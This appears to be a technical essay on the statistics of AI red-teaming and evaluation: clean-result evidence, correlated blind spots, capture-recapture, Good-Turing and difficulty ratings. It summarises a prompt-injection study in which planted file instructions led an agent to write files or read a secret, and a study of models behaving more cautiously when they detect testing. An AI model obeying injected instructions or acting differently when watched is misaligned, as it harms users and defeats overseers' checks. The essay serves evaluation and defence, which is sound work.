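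| Request | Flagged at least once in 50 tries | Flagged again on one fresh run | Expert confirms the flagged response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model never fails, judge wrongly flags 1% of responses | 39% | 1% | no |
| Model fails on 1% of tries, judge is perfect | 39% | 1% | yes |
| Model fails on half of tries, judge is perfect | nearly 100% | 50% | yes |
| Model never fails, judge misreads its usual reply | 100% | 100% | no |

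A fresh run can't distinguish the first two rows, and it passes the fourth, where the judge is wrong every time. Rereading the flagged response gets all four right. For a release decision, the assessor should therefore keep the original response and have someone else judge it, preferably a person who knows the subject. A panel of automated judges is a weaker substitute, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which almost all the judges agreed and were wrong.

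Expert checking is expensive, but only the flagged responses need it. If a safe model gets 100 requests with 50 tries each and the false-alarm rate is 1%, the expert checks about 50 of the 5,000 responses. The same paper recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first, so the expert can read them until one proves not to be a false alarm.

Fresh runs are still useful for measuring how often a confirmed failure happens. *The Great Pretender* contrasts the usual score, which counts a request if at least one of k tries succeeds, with a stricter one that requires all k to succeed. If each try has a 50% chance of success, a request tried five times has a 97% chance of counting under the usual score and a 3% chance under the stricter one. The usual score suits the release decision because an attacker needs only one success. An engineer checking a repair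 needs the failure rate, because a failure that appeared on 1% of tries will usually be absent from the next fifty even if nobody has fixed anything.

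## What a clean result says about failures nobody found

A model that fails on 1% of tries has about a 60% chance of getting through fifty tries without a failure, while a model that never fails is certain to do so. After fifty clean tries, an assessor should therefore think it somewhat less likely that the model is the first kind, and the two probabilities determine how much less.

### How far a clean result should move us

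The *likelihood ratio* of a result is its probability if the model is unsafe divided by its probability if the model is safe. Multiplying the odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds. The fifty clean tries have a ratio of 0.6, so an assessor who began with even odds should now put the chance that the model is unsafe at 38%.

More generally, suppose each run of a method finds a failure with probability q₁ in an unsafe model and q₀ in an acceptable one. After n independent clean runs, the ratio is

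Λ = [ (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀) ]ⁿ

Kaur (2026) uses this formula in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* to work out how much evidence a clean result provides. One example has 520 harmful requests, the same number as the widely used AdvBench benchmark. The assessor wants to know whether a model fails at a given rate or at half that rate, and sees no failures.

| Failure rates compared | Likelihood ratio of 520 clean results | Chance of the worse model, from even odds | Clean results needed to cut the odds tenfold |
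|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% | 458 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 49% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% and 0.0005% | 0.997 | 49.9% | 460,514 |

The evidence weakens when harm is rare, because both models nearly always pass. At a failure rate of 0.01%, 520 requests produce 0.05 failures on average, so they usually produce none.

The amount of evidence needed depends on the stakes. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. That regulator should wait for a ratio of 0.01, which takes 915 clean results at a failure rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, so existing suites are long enough for common kinds of harm but far too short for rare ones.

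Even these numbers are too favorable, because they assume that every request is independent. Many lists contain groups of similar requests, and a model that refuses one request in a group will probably refuse the others. If the requests come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 520 requests provide about as much information as 274 independent ones, by a standard approximation.

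A better method helps more than a longer list of requests. Kaur measures evidence in *bits*, where one bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe. If a method succeeds on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a clean run has a ratio of 0.1/0.9. This divides the odds by nine, which is 3.17 bits of evidence. Matching that run would take about 4,400 clean results from a list of requests on which the unsafe model fails 0.1% of the time.

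But a high success rate against unsafe models isn't enough. If the method also succeeds on 85% of acceptable models, perhaps because its judge raises false alarms, a clean run has a ratio of 0.1/0.15. That gives 0.58 bits, and five clean runs give 2.92 bits, still less than one run of the other method. If it succeeds on 90% of both, a clean run gives no evidence. These rates are illustrative, and Kaur doesn't attribute them to any real tool. An attack success rate usually describes one model, so it doesn't show which kind of method we have.

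A "run" here means a whole campaign. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has made one run, and a second independent run needs a different person or a fresh start. An assessor can estimate q₁ by trying the method on a model known to be unsafe. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires models that everyone agrees are acceptable.

The models with planted behaviours in *AuditBench* could provide a value for q₁. The agent that used only ordinary chat had a 37% success rate. If it never raised a false alarm, one clean audit would have a ratio of 0.63, or about 0.67 bits. Sixteen clean audits of the same model would seem to have a ratio of 0.63¹⁶, which divides the odds by about 1,600.

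That would be a serious mistake if the agent always found some behaviours and never found others. If it found 37% of behaviours every time and never found the rest, sixteen clean audits would have the same ratio as one.

### Why clean results don't simply add up

Different methods can have the same problem as repeated audits. An assessor can multiply the methods' likelihood ratios only if one method missing an unsafe model doesn't make another more likely to miss it. Separate teams and separate code don't guarantee this.

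Eckhardt and Lee explained why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They studied systems that run several separately written programs and take a majority vote, to find out how often the programs would fail together. Their argument also works for test methods if we replace "a program fails on an input" with "a method misses a failure".

Let θ(t) be the probability that a method, picked at random from those an assessor might use, misses failure t. If the assessor picks two methods separately, the probability that both miss failure t is θ(t)². For a failure picked at random, we average over t:

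P(both miss) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The second step uses the definition of variance. If the methods were independent, the answer would be the squared average miss rate, (E[θ])². The variance of difficulty adds to this, and is zero only when every failure is equally hard to find.

Suppose 90% of failures are easy to find and 10% are hard, and each method misses 10% of the easy ones and 90% of the hard ones. Each method's overall miss rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If two methods' misses were independent across all failures, both would miss 0.18² ≈ 0.032 of them. If their misses are independent only within each group, both miss 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, almost three times as many.

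| Number of methods | Chance that all miss | Chance if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 9% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 7.4% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 3.5% | 0.000004% |

Half of the failures that the first method misses are hard, so the second method misses 50% of the failures the first one missed, instead of the usual 18%. A failure that both methods miss has a 90% chance of being hard, and a third method of the same sort probably won't find it either.

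If an unsafe model has exactly one such failure and the methods never raise false alarms, the first clean result divides the odds that the model is unsafe by 5.6. The second divides them by only 2, and the tenth by about 1.1. Variation in difficulty is enough to cause this decline, even if the methods don't copy each other. This is one reason to sort test cases by difficulty.

The model under test can also be the common cause. If it detects the testing and behaves well for that reason, every method may come back clean at once. Kaur points out that the combined evidence from the tests, no matter how many there are, is then limited by what the model's decision to behave well reveals about it. A success rate measured on a reference model that doesn't behave this way would also be too optimistic.

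### Programs that failed together

Experiments can test whether failures really coincide this much. Supporters of majority-vote software hoped that separately written programs would rarely fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 programs that students at two American universities had written from the same specification.

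The programs used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked alone and weren't allowed to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared 241 outputs per input with those of a carefully checked reference program. Any discrepancy counted as a failure.

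Six of the programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly a hundred standard deviations above the prediction, and eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the programs' limited precision. Students at both universities made the same mistakes, so a common teacher doesn't explain them.

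Algirdas Avižienis, a leading supporter of the voting approach, and several of his former students objected strongly. They said that the student programmers had followed too casual a process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which identical faults had been rare.

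Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in one of the Los Angeles experiments, though they conceded that its inputs may have been deliberately difficult. They found no evidence that any of those experiments had tested independence. They also didn't accept that the rarity of identical faults settled the matter, since programs can fail on the same input because of mistakes that look unrelated. This is one side's account of a bitter argument. Its best point, which doesn't depend on who was more careful, is that a NASA-led group that included one of the critics also rejected independence after testing 20 programs written by a process close to the one the critics recommended.

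Knight and Leveson's result came from one fairly small problem. They concluded that calculations assuming independence could make voting look too reliable, not that voting was useless.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the same specification to five coding agents, running 23 models between them, and asked for programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs made the same geometrical error, using the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

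Changing the language or the agent often made no difference to which inputs a program failed on. Ron and colleagues compared 146 pairs of programs in different languages, where both programs had failed at least once. In 81 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But more than half of the 387 came from one program that failed 10,469 times, and two better programs could easily outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, apparently the ones affected by the common error.

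These experiments tested programs, not red-teaming tools, so the numbers don't carry over. But an assessor who builds three automated attackers on models from three companies is relying on a similar assumption, and shouldn't take for granted that the attackers will miss different failures. Checking the assumption may also be impossible where it matters most. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence when failure rates have to be extremely low.

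### Methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's result has a more hopeful version for methods that work differently. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, gave each method its own difficulty function. If θ_A(t) and θ_B(t) are the chances that methods A and B miss fault t, then

P(both miss) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

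The covariance is positive when the same faults are hard for both methods. It is negative when faults that are hard for one are easy for the other, and the pair then does better than it would if the methods were independent. Running one method twice never gives this benefit, because the covariance is then a variance, which can't be negative.

They illustrated the formula with data from an experiment on railway signalling software. Psychologists had put eight faults into each of two programs. They trained some computer science students to check the code by reading it and others to test the program by running it. They got usable results from 27 checkers and 36 testers. Some faults were much easier for one group to find. For example, 15% of the checkers missed one fault in the second program, compared with 94% of the testers. For another fault, the figures were 81% and 28%.

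The table shows the average share of faults each combination would miss. The combined figures are calculated from the individual miss rates because nobody worked in pairs.

| | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if misses were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

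On both programs, one checker and one tester together did better than two checkers or two testers, even though checkers were better than testers on average. On the second program, the mixed pair also did better than it would have if checkers and testers missed faults independently. Littlewood and colleagues prove more generally that if two methods are equally good when each is applied twice, applying each once is better than applying either twice. A laboratory with two more weeks for red-teaming, and no reason to think one approach stronger, should therefore probably spend one week on each of two different approaches.

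This experiment is of limited use for interpreting clean results, because the psychologists chose faults that both checkers and testers could in principle find. It therefore included no faults that neither group could find, which are the ones we worry about in an AI assessment. Sixteen faults are also too few to show how often real methods complement each other. On the related question of voting, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, found clear evidence that using different programs brings some gain in reliability, but no agreement on how much.

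### Counting the rest from the overlap

When methods do find failures, the overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of how many remain unfound. The technique, *capture-recapture*, comes from counting animals. Biologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and count how many fish in a second catch have marks.

Suppose one method finds 30 failures, another finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The second method found 12 of the first method's 30, or 40%. If it finds 40% of all failures, its 20 imply a total of 50. The two lists together contain 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 different failures, so about 12 remain. In general, for lists of n₁ and n₂ failures with m in common,

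estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

Chapman's correction for small numbers, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, gives 49 here. Software engineers have applied this kind of estimate to defects for decades. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) traces this to work by Eick and colleagues, who treated each inspector's list of defects as a separate catch.

The estimate's accuracy depends on how close the methods are to being independent. The first row below uses the easy and hard failures from the earlier calculation, and the second uses the miss rates from the second railway program, scaled to 100 faults. The last two rows come from the ten-request example. A and C have no failures in common, so their estimate uses Chapman's formula.

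| | Actual failures | Found by the two methods | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same failures hard for both | 100 | 91 | 92 |
| Methods with different weaknesses | 100 | 82 | 115 |
| Methods A and B | at least 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Methods A and C | at least 8 | 8 | 20 |

When methods share blind spots, their findings overlap too much and the estimate is too low. In the first row, the estimate is one remaining failure when there are nine. Methods A and B overlap completely, so the estimate implies that they found everything, although C found two more failures. When methods complement each other, the estimate is too high. A and C appear to imply 20 failures in an assessment with only ten requests.

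Failures that neither method could ever find are a worse problem than hard-to-find ones, because they don't affect any of the three numbers in the formula. If the first example had 25 more such failures, the numbers would still be 30, 20 and 12, and the estimate would still be 50. An assessor who suspects shared blind spots can reasonably treat 50 as a minimum.

With three methods, statisticians can allow for dependence between pairs, but they still have to assume something about all three together that the data can't confirm. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested how much this assumption matters. The researcher used several incomplete logs of AI agents' actions to estimate how many actions were missing from every log, then checked the estimates against a complete record.

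When simulated losses removed records one at a time and at random, the 95% intervals contained the true number about 95% of the time. Theodoro then made losses a fifth more likely for the actions that one of the logs couldn't record anyway. Only 19% of the intervals then contained the true number, but they were barely wider than before and nothing in the output indicated a problem.

The method did much better on a live system where the logging software really crashed and restarted. There the intervals contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, or 269 of 300 if we count the 23 runs that Theodoro excluded for data problems as failures. This depended on comparing the logs with a different kind of evidence, a record of the state the agents left the system in. With only the two activity logs, the intervals contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs. So two similar attack programs in a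 portfolio are a poor pair for this calculation.

Matching records of the same failure is also difficult. In one of Theodoro's simulations, 95% of the intervals contained the true value when every action had an exact identifier, but only 40% did when the researcher matched records by what the action did. A language model's failures don't come with identifiers, so someone has to decide whether two red-teamers who got the model to explain a lock-picking technique in different words have found one failure or two.

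Few people have tried capture-recapture on language models. Theodoro cites one study that used it to estimate how complete a language model's security audits were, and another that applied it to language-model judges looking for mislabelled data. The second study's intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than a count of the errors found.

### Kinds of failure seen only once

The *Good-Turing estimate* needs only one list. Suppose an assessor runs 1,000 random tests and sees twelve kinds of failure, five of them only once. The estimated probability that the next test reveals a new kind is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), it came out of his codebreaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park.

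It works because, in a random ordering of the 1,000 tests, the last test finds a new kind of failure only if no other test found that kind. Five tests found a kind that no other test found, so the chance that one of them comes last is 5/1,000.

Software testers use the estimate in *fuzzing*, feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. *STADS* (2018) treats each path through the program's code as a species and uses the estimate to decide when to stop testing. In its example, the chance that the next input would reach a new path was 7 in a million after twelve hours and 0.8 in a million after a day. These figures are upper limits on the chance that the next input exposes a new vulnerability, because most new paths are harmless.

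The same formula can help decide whether to release a system. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, point out that ten defects behind an obscure menu put fewer users at risk than one on the sign-in screen. Capture-recapture would rate the ten as more serious. If each test is a random user's experience, Good-Turing instead estimates how many users will encounter a defect that nobody has reported.

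They describe the estimate as an upper bound, but it is one only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, it averaged 29.3% when the true probability averaged 27.7%. In 47% of the samples it was below the true figure. A careful assessor needs a margin for error, and the margin can be large. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that the estimate is, with probability 1 − γ, within

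1/N + 2.42 √( ln(4/γ) / N )

of the truth after N tests. For 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, that is 16 percentage points, which swamps an estimate of 0.5%. The guarantee covers every possible distribution, so the typical error is smaller.

The simple estimate is most misleading when testing finds no failures. No kind of failure has then been seen exactly once, so the estimate is zero. But Kaur's calculation for 520 clean results gives a 95% upper limit of 0.57%, or about one failure in 174 requests, and the assessor should report that limit.

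If a developer recalculates the estimate after every test and releases the model as soon as the result looks low enough, the estimate will sometimes be low only by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit that remains valid however often the developer checks.

Their method resembles a betting game. To check whether the chance of a new kind of failure is at least u, imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar. After each test, the gambler's money is multiplied by

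1 + λ (u − x)

where λ is a stake between 0 and 1, and x is 1 if the test revealed a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise. If the true chance is u or more, the gambler can't expect to make money. Large winnings are therefore evidence that the chance is below u. Because the true chance falls as testing uncovers more failures, Li and colleagues also combine many gamblers who start at different times. On records of real sessions with coding agents, their limits were tighter than those from a standard Good-Turing calculation, even one that made no allowance for repeated looks.

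All of this depends on what counts as a new kind of failure. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) grouped pieces of language-model output by how many words they shared. With the finer of two groupings, nearly every piece was its own kind, and the estimate stayed close to 1, as if there would always be more kinds to find. An assessor could get almost any estimate by changing how outputs are grouped. Li and colleagues suggest a definition tied to a decision, in which a failure is new if the fixes for earlier failures wouldn't have prevented it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies the same statistics to the situations a machine-learning system meets in use, also requires someone to define them first.

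Near-copies distort this estimate as well. In the ten-request example, with each request counted as its own kind of failure, methods A and C find eight failures once each in 20 runs, so the estimate is 8/20, or 40%. Adding B brings the total to 30 runs. A and B both find six of the failures, leaving only two that appear once, so the estimate drops to 2/30, or about 7%, even though the assessor has learned nothing new about the model. The formula requires independent random tests, and three methods on the same ten requests don't provide them. When methods share blind spots, both this estimate and capture-recapture understate the remaining danger.

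### Failures the tests can't reach

Even a perfect estimate applies only to the kind of testing that produced it. Kaur argues this with a hypothetical harm that occurs only for a certain type of request, which makes up almost none of the test set but nearly all of what users ask. Repeated tests can come back clean while the model still fails most of its users. Without some assumption that links the tests to real use, a clean result sets no limit on the failure rate after release.

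Some evidence suggests that the gap is real. Kaur compared the requests in two well-known lists of harmful requests with 9,089 genuine messages to chatbots. On a measure of shared vocabulary, requests within the lists had an average similarity of 0.18, compared with 0.06 between the lists and the genuine messages. As Kaur acknowledges, lists of attacks should differ from ordinary conversation. A fairer comparison would use a large public collection of real attacks, but we don't have one.

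Li and colleagues can correct for a mismatch if the assessor knows how the two distributions differ. An assessor may know this for a coding assistant with millions of recorded sessions, but is much less likely to know it for attackers, who look for whatever the tests left out. For security testing, *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the Good-Turing estimate to attackers who have no more resources than the assessor and whose fuzzers are no more efficient. The estimate doesn't apply to someone with a new kind of attack, because they are sampling from a different distribution. A proof can rule out every attack within a stated set of inputs, but only for the property it covers.

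An assessor can at least check whether an estimate is badly wrong. One way is to hold back a method that works on a different principle, estimate the remaining failures from the other methods, and then run the held-back one. In the ten-request example, the estimate from A and B is that no failures remain, but C then finds two. Finding nothing new with the held-back method is more encouraging than another clean result from a method similar to A, though it is still weak evidence that an attack nobody has thought of would fail.

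## Sorting test cases by difficulty to show thin coverage

A total count of failures doesn't show how many methods found each one. Researchers in automated theorem proving track this by calculating a difficulty rating for each test problem from a results table. An assessor can use the same calculation to find which parts of an assessment depend on one method.

### How theorem proving rates its problems

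An automated theorem prover is a program that searches for a proof of a logical or mathematical statement. Developers usually test provers on the TPTP library (Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers), which dates from 1993. Sutcliffe, Fuchs and Suttner, in *Progress in Automated Theorem Proving, 1997–2001*, explain how the library rates its problems. One prover *subsumes* another if it solves everything the other solves and at least one problem more. Subsumed provers drop out of the calculation, although some of the better ones return if too few are left. The rating is then

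rating = remaining provers that fail on the problem / all remaining provers

A problem with a rating of 0 is "easy", one with a rating of 1 is "unsolved", and anything in between is "difficult". Dropping the subsumed provers keeps weak systems from making every problem look hard. Because provers specialise, the library calculates ratings separately for each class of similar problems. The number of classes grew from 16 in 2001 to 223 by 2023.

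The problems don't change, so a falling average rating is evidence that provers are getting better. Ratings clearly fell between 2011 and 2016. Between 2015 and 2023 they were roughly flat, even though the number of problems solved rose slightly, from 19,762 to 20,227 out of 25,325. Ratings may have levelled off because developers spent the time extending their provers to new kinds of logic.

Ratings can also rise when provers improve as a group. Suppose an assessor of the ten requests starts with method A alone. Requests 1 to 6 have a rating of 0 and the other four a rating of 1, so the average is 0.4. Adding method C breaks two more requests, but C fails on the six that A broke. The first eight requests now have a rating of 1/2, and the average rises to 0.6. TPTP's maintainers therefore also calculate a version in which each problem keeps its lowest rating to date. In that version, the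 average falls from 0.4 to 0.3.

As with the best-of-portfolio result, comparing two models' ratings makes sense only if the methods are the same.

### The same request can be harder in a different portfolio

A high rating here means the methods rarely got the model to fail. These are the ratings for the ten requests with and without B, the near-copy of A.

| Requests | Rating with A, B and C | Rating with A and C |
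|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 7–8 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 1 |

Requests 7 and 8 look twice as hard as the first six when B is in the portfolio, but all eight look equally hard without it, even though the model and the requests are the same. Difficulty in this sense depends on the portfolio as well as the test case, so an assessor who publishes a difficulty rating should name the methods used to produce it.

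The subsumption rule doesn't remove exact duplicates, so it keeps B, which finds the same failures as A. If B had missed request 6, A would subsume it, the rule would remove B, and the ratings would be those in the last column.

It also works poorly for attacks that involve luck. Suppose an assessor runs the same attack twice on ten requests, with a 30% chance of success on each request in each run. One run subsumes the other only about 18% of the time, and with a hundred requests it almost never does. An assessor therefore has to look for near-copies directly, perhaps by checking which attacks share code and keeping one from each family.

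### Grading by effort instead

MIPLIB, a library of optimisation problems such as scheduling and network design, classes its problems by how much effort they take to solve. A problem is "easy" if an ordinary solver with its standard settings can solve it in under an hour on a desktop computer, using at most 16 threads. It is "hard" if somebody has solved it with a longer run, special hardware or a special algorithm. It is "open" if nobody has reported solving it.

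Near-copies don't affect these classes. If A and B take minutes and C takes an expert a month, requests 1 to 6 are easy, 7 and 8 are hard, and 9 and 10 are open, with or without B. This classification is probably more useful for a release decision than the TPTP rating, because the effort an attack needs determines who can carry it out.

Difficulty classes change over time. In April 2024, MIPLIB moved 30 problems from hard to easy. Two problems in its 2010 edition went from open to easy in July 2018. A request that takes a month of expert work can likewise become easy as soon as the expert publishes the prompt.

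Effort classes don't show thin coverage. One quick attack is enough to class a request as easy, even if every other method in the portfolio fails on it. To show both difficulty and coverage, an assessor can report the least effort that any successful method needed and the number of methods that succeeded.

### Estimating difficulty and ability together

A TPTP rating gives every remaining prover the same weight. *Item response theory*, a set of statistical methods from exam design, instead estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the people answering them at the same time. For AI safety benchmarks, the models take the exam and the prompts are the questions, or "items". In the commonest version, the probability that model m responds safely to item j is

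P = 1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θₘ − bⱼ)))

Here θₘ is the model's ability and bⱼ is the item's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. The item's *discrimination*, aⱼ, is how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance of passing if the discrimination is 1 and a 95% chance if it is 3. A computer searches for the values that best fit the observed passes and failures.

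A difficult benchmark item here is one on which even fairly safe models misbehave. This is nearly the opposite of difficulty in the ratings above, where a high TPTP rating means that attacks seldom work on a request.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to 192 chat models and eight safety benchmarks. Five test whether a model refuses harmful requests. The other three cover truthfulness, harm in health questions, and needless refusal of harmless requests that look dangerous. Each model answered each prompt once at temperature zero, and each benchmark's prescribed judge scored the answers.

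To test whether the benchmarks all measure the same thing, the researchers took 134 models with complete scores, estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, and looked for common factors. A single "safety" factor explained 47% of the variation. Three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. They are confident that there are at least two factors, but less sure of the third.

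Models that did well on two of the tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on the test of needless refusal, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A model can therefore raise its average score by refusing more requests of every kind. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting each ability separately and justifying the weights in any average.

They also tried to shorten the tests by choosing each item according to how the model had done so far. On three benchmarks, about ten such items estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. But with fifty items, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

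The last experiment looked for models that behave differently during a test. The researchers told some models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either on every item or only on certain ones. They then looked for improbable patterns, such as passing hard items while failing easy ones. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, this method caught at least 90% of the runs where models were cautious on certain items, but only 35% of those where they were cautious throughout. Adding a comparison with the model's earlier ability raised detection to between 94% and 97%. These models were following an instruction, though, and a model that had learned to hide its behaviour might be harder to catch.

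### Why the statistical version suits benchmarks better than portfolios

Item response theory works poorly for the test cases that matter most for coverage. The best-fitting difficulty is minus infinity for an item that every model passes and infinity for one that every model fails. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed items with no variation and unanswered items, reducing the total from 5,255 to 5,067. If we treated the three attack methods as the exam takers, requests 9 and 10 would also be removed.

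Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, also discard items with almost no variation when they build short tests, because an item helps to rank models only if their results on it differ. This is sensible for ranking, but a request that every model so far has refused may be the only one in its harm category, and a shortened test without it couldn't detect the first model to comply.

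Their results also show that ability estimates can separate models with similar plain scores. On a benchmark of 1,000 attacks, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Two models that scored 95.7% and 99.9% were nearly five units apart in estimated ability. Counting failures also reveals the difference, since the first model had 43 and the second had one.

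Portfolios are also too small to fit the formula reliably. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and fitted the formula to each. On the AdvBench benchmark, the 25 items that discriminated best in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. Adding assumptions that pull in extreme estimates raised this to 68%. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites a warning by Jiang and colleagues that thirty test-takers are too few to estimate item difficulty and discrimination well. Few safety assessments have even thirty methods, so a simple fraction is probably better for a single portfolio.

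The formula also assumes that stronger methods do better on everything, so it doesn't fit method C, which succeeds only where A and B fail. Kandanaarachchi and Smith-Miles (2023), in *Comprehensive Algorithm Portfolio Evaluation using Item Response Theory*, handle such cases by swapping the roles, so that each algorithm is an exam question and each problem is a student. Their version estimates how hard a problem each algorithm can handle and how consistent the algorithm is. It also labels an algorithm "anomalous" if it does better on hard problems than on easy ones. Such an algorithm may look poor on average, but it is the kind that fills gaps in a portfolio.

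### Breaking the total down by harm category

Sorting test cases by difficulty is more informative when they are also sorted by type of harm. For example, the ten requests might cover four types of harm but miss a fifth that the developer's policy also forbids.

| Harm category | Requests | Failures found | Methods that succeeded | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 1–4 | 4 of 4 | A, B | 1/3 |
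| Harassment | 5–6 | 2 of 2 | A, B | 1/3 |
| Weapons | 7–8 | 2 of 2 | C | 2/3 |
| Hacking | 9–10 | 0 of 2 | none | 1 |
| Stalking | none | – | – | – |

The total is still eight out of ten, but all the evidence about weapons comes from C. Only two requests test hacking and none test stalking, which a score calculated from the results table can't show.

The easy requests also make up most of the total. If the developer blocks the trick that A and B share, the number of failures falls from eight to two, which looks like a 75% improvement, but the model still helps with weapons. If the assessor instead adds ninety fraud requests that A and B can break, the failure rate rises from 80% to 98%, although we have learned nothing more about weapons or hacking.

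Existing benchmarks have similar problems. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, points out that the WildJailbreak benchmark mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that test for needless refusal. The harmful prompts are more closely associated with safety and the harmless ones with general reasoning, so an average can hide the difference. It is also useful to divide results by language. An attack success rate combines how hard a prompt is with how well a model handles the language. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) separates the two by applying item response theory to 61 model configurations and ten languages.

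A finer breakdown leaves fewer requests in each category. If the two hacking requests are a random sample and a method fails on both, the assessor can rule out only success rates above 78%, with 95% confidence. With thirty failures out of thirty, the limit would be about 10%. It is therefore better to choose a few categories in advance and write enough requests for each than to divide ten requests among fifteen categories.

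### Five attacks of one type or two of two types

A small red-teaming experiment shows how a count and a breakdown can favour different methods. Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, tested an AI agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model from OpenAI. The agent could read and write files, send email and browse the web. The researchers put malicious instructions in files the agent would read, then searched for sequences of actions that led it to obey them. They used Go-Explore, an algorithm that saves situations it has reached and returns to them to try something new.

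An attack counted as verified only if the agent read an injected instruction, immediately carried out a dangerous operation, and succeeded. One search program with several enhancements found five verified attacks, all of which made the agent write to a file. Three simpler programs, running for a minute each, together found two, one that made the agent write to a file and one that made it read a secret.

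The enhanced program found five attacks, all of one type, while the group found two attacks of different types. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that groups find a wider variety of attacks, while single optimised programs find more attacks of the same type.

That conclusion is much too strong for the data. The comparison used one *random seed*, the number that determines a program's random choices, and the difference in types depends on one attack. In another experiment, with five seeds and two versions of the program, the number of alerts per run ranged from 0 to 16. Between 70% and 90% of alerts in the study were false alarms. One of the group's three programs produced both of its attacks, and the other two had marginal contributions of zero, so the variety didn't come from combining programs.

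Diminishing returns are clearer in larger groups. As the number of programs grew to 100, the number of reported attacks rose from 10 to 54, but the number of attack types reached four at about 20 programs and rose no further. The paper's count of 13 verified attacks doesn't include these runs, so some of the 54 may be false alarms.

Every attack that got past a filter for suspicious prompts was of the file-writing type. The filter had apparently stopped the other types, so the search programs kept finding the same weakness. With 50 programs, the count was 27 with the filter and 10 without it, so a developer who saw only the totals might have thought the filter was harmful and removed it.

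### What "unsolved" can mean

A case rated 1 may be one where the model is safe, one that could never register as a failure, or one that nobody has seriously tried. Critics can reasonably object that putting all three in the hardest class measures ignorance rather than difficulty.

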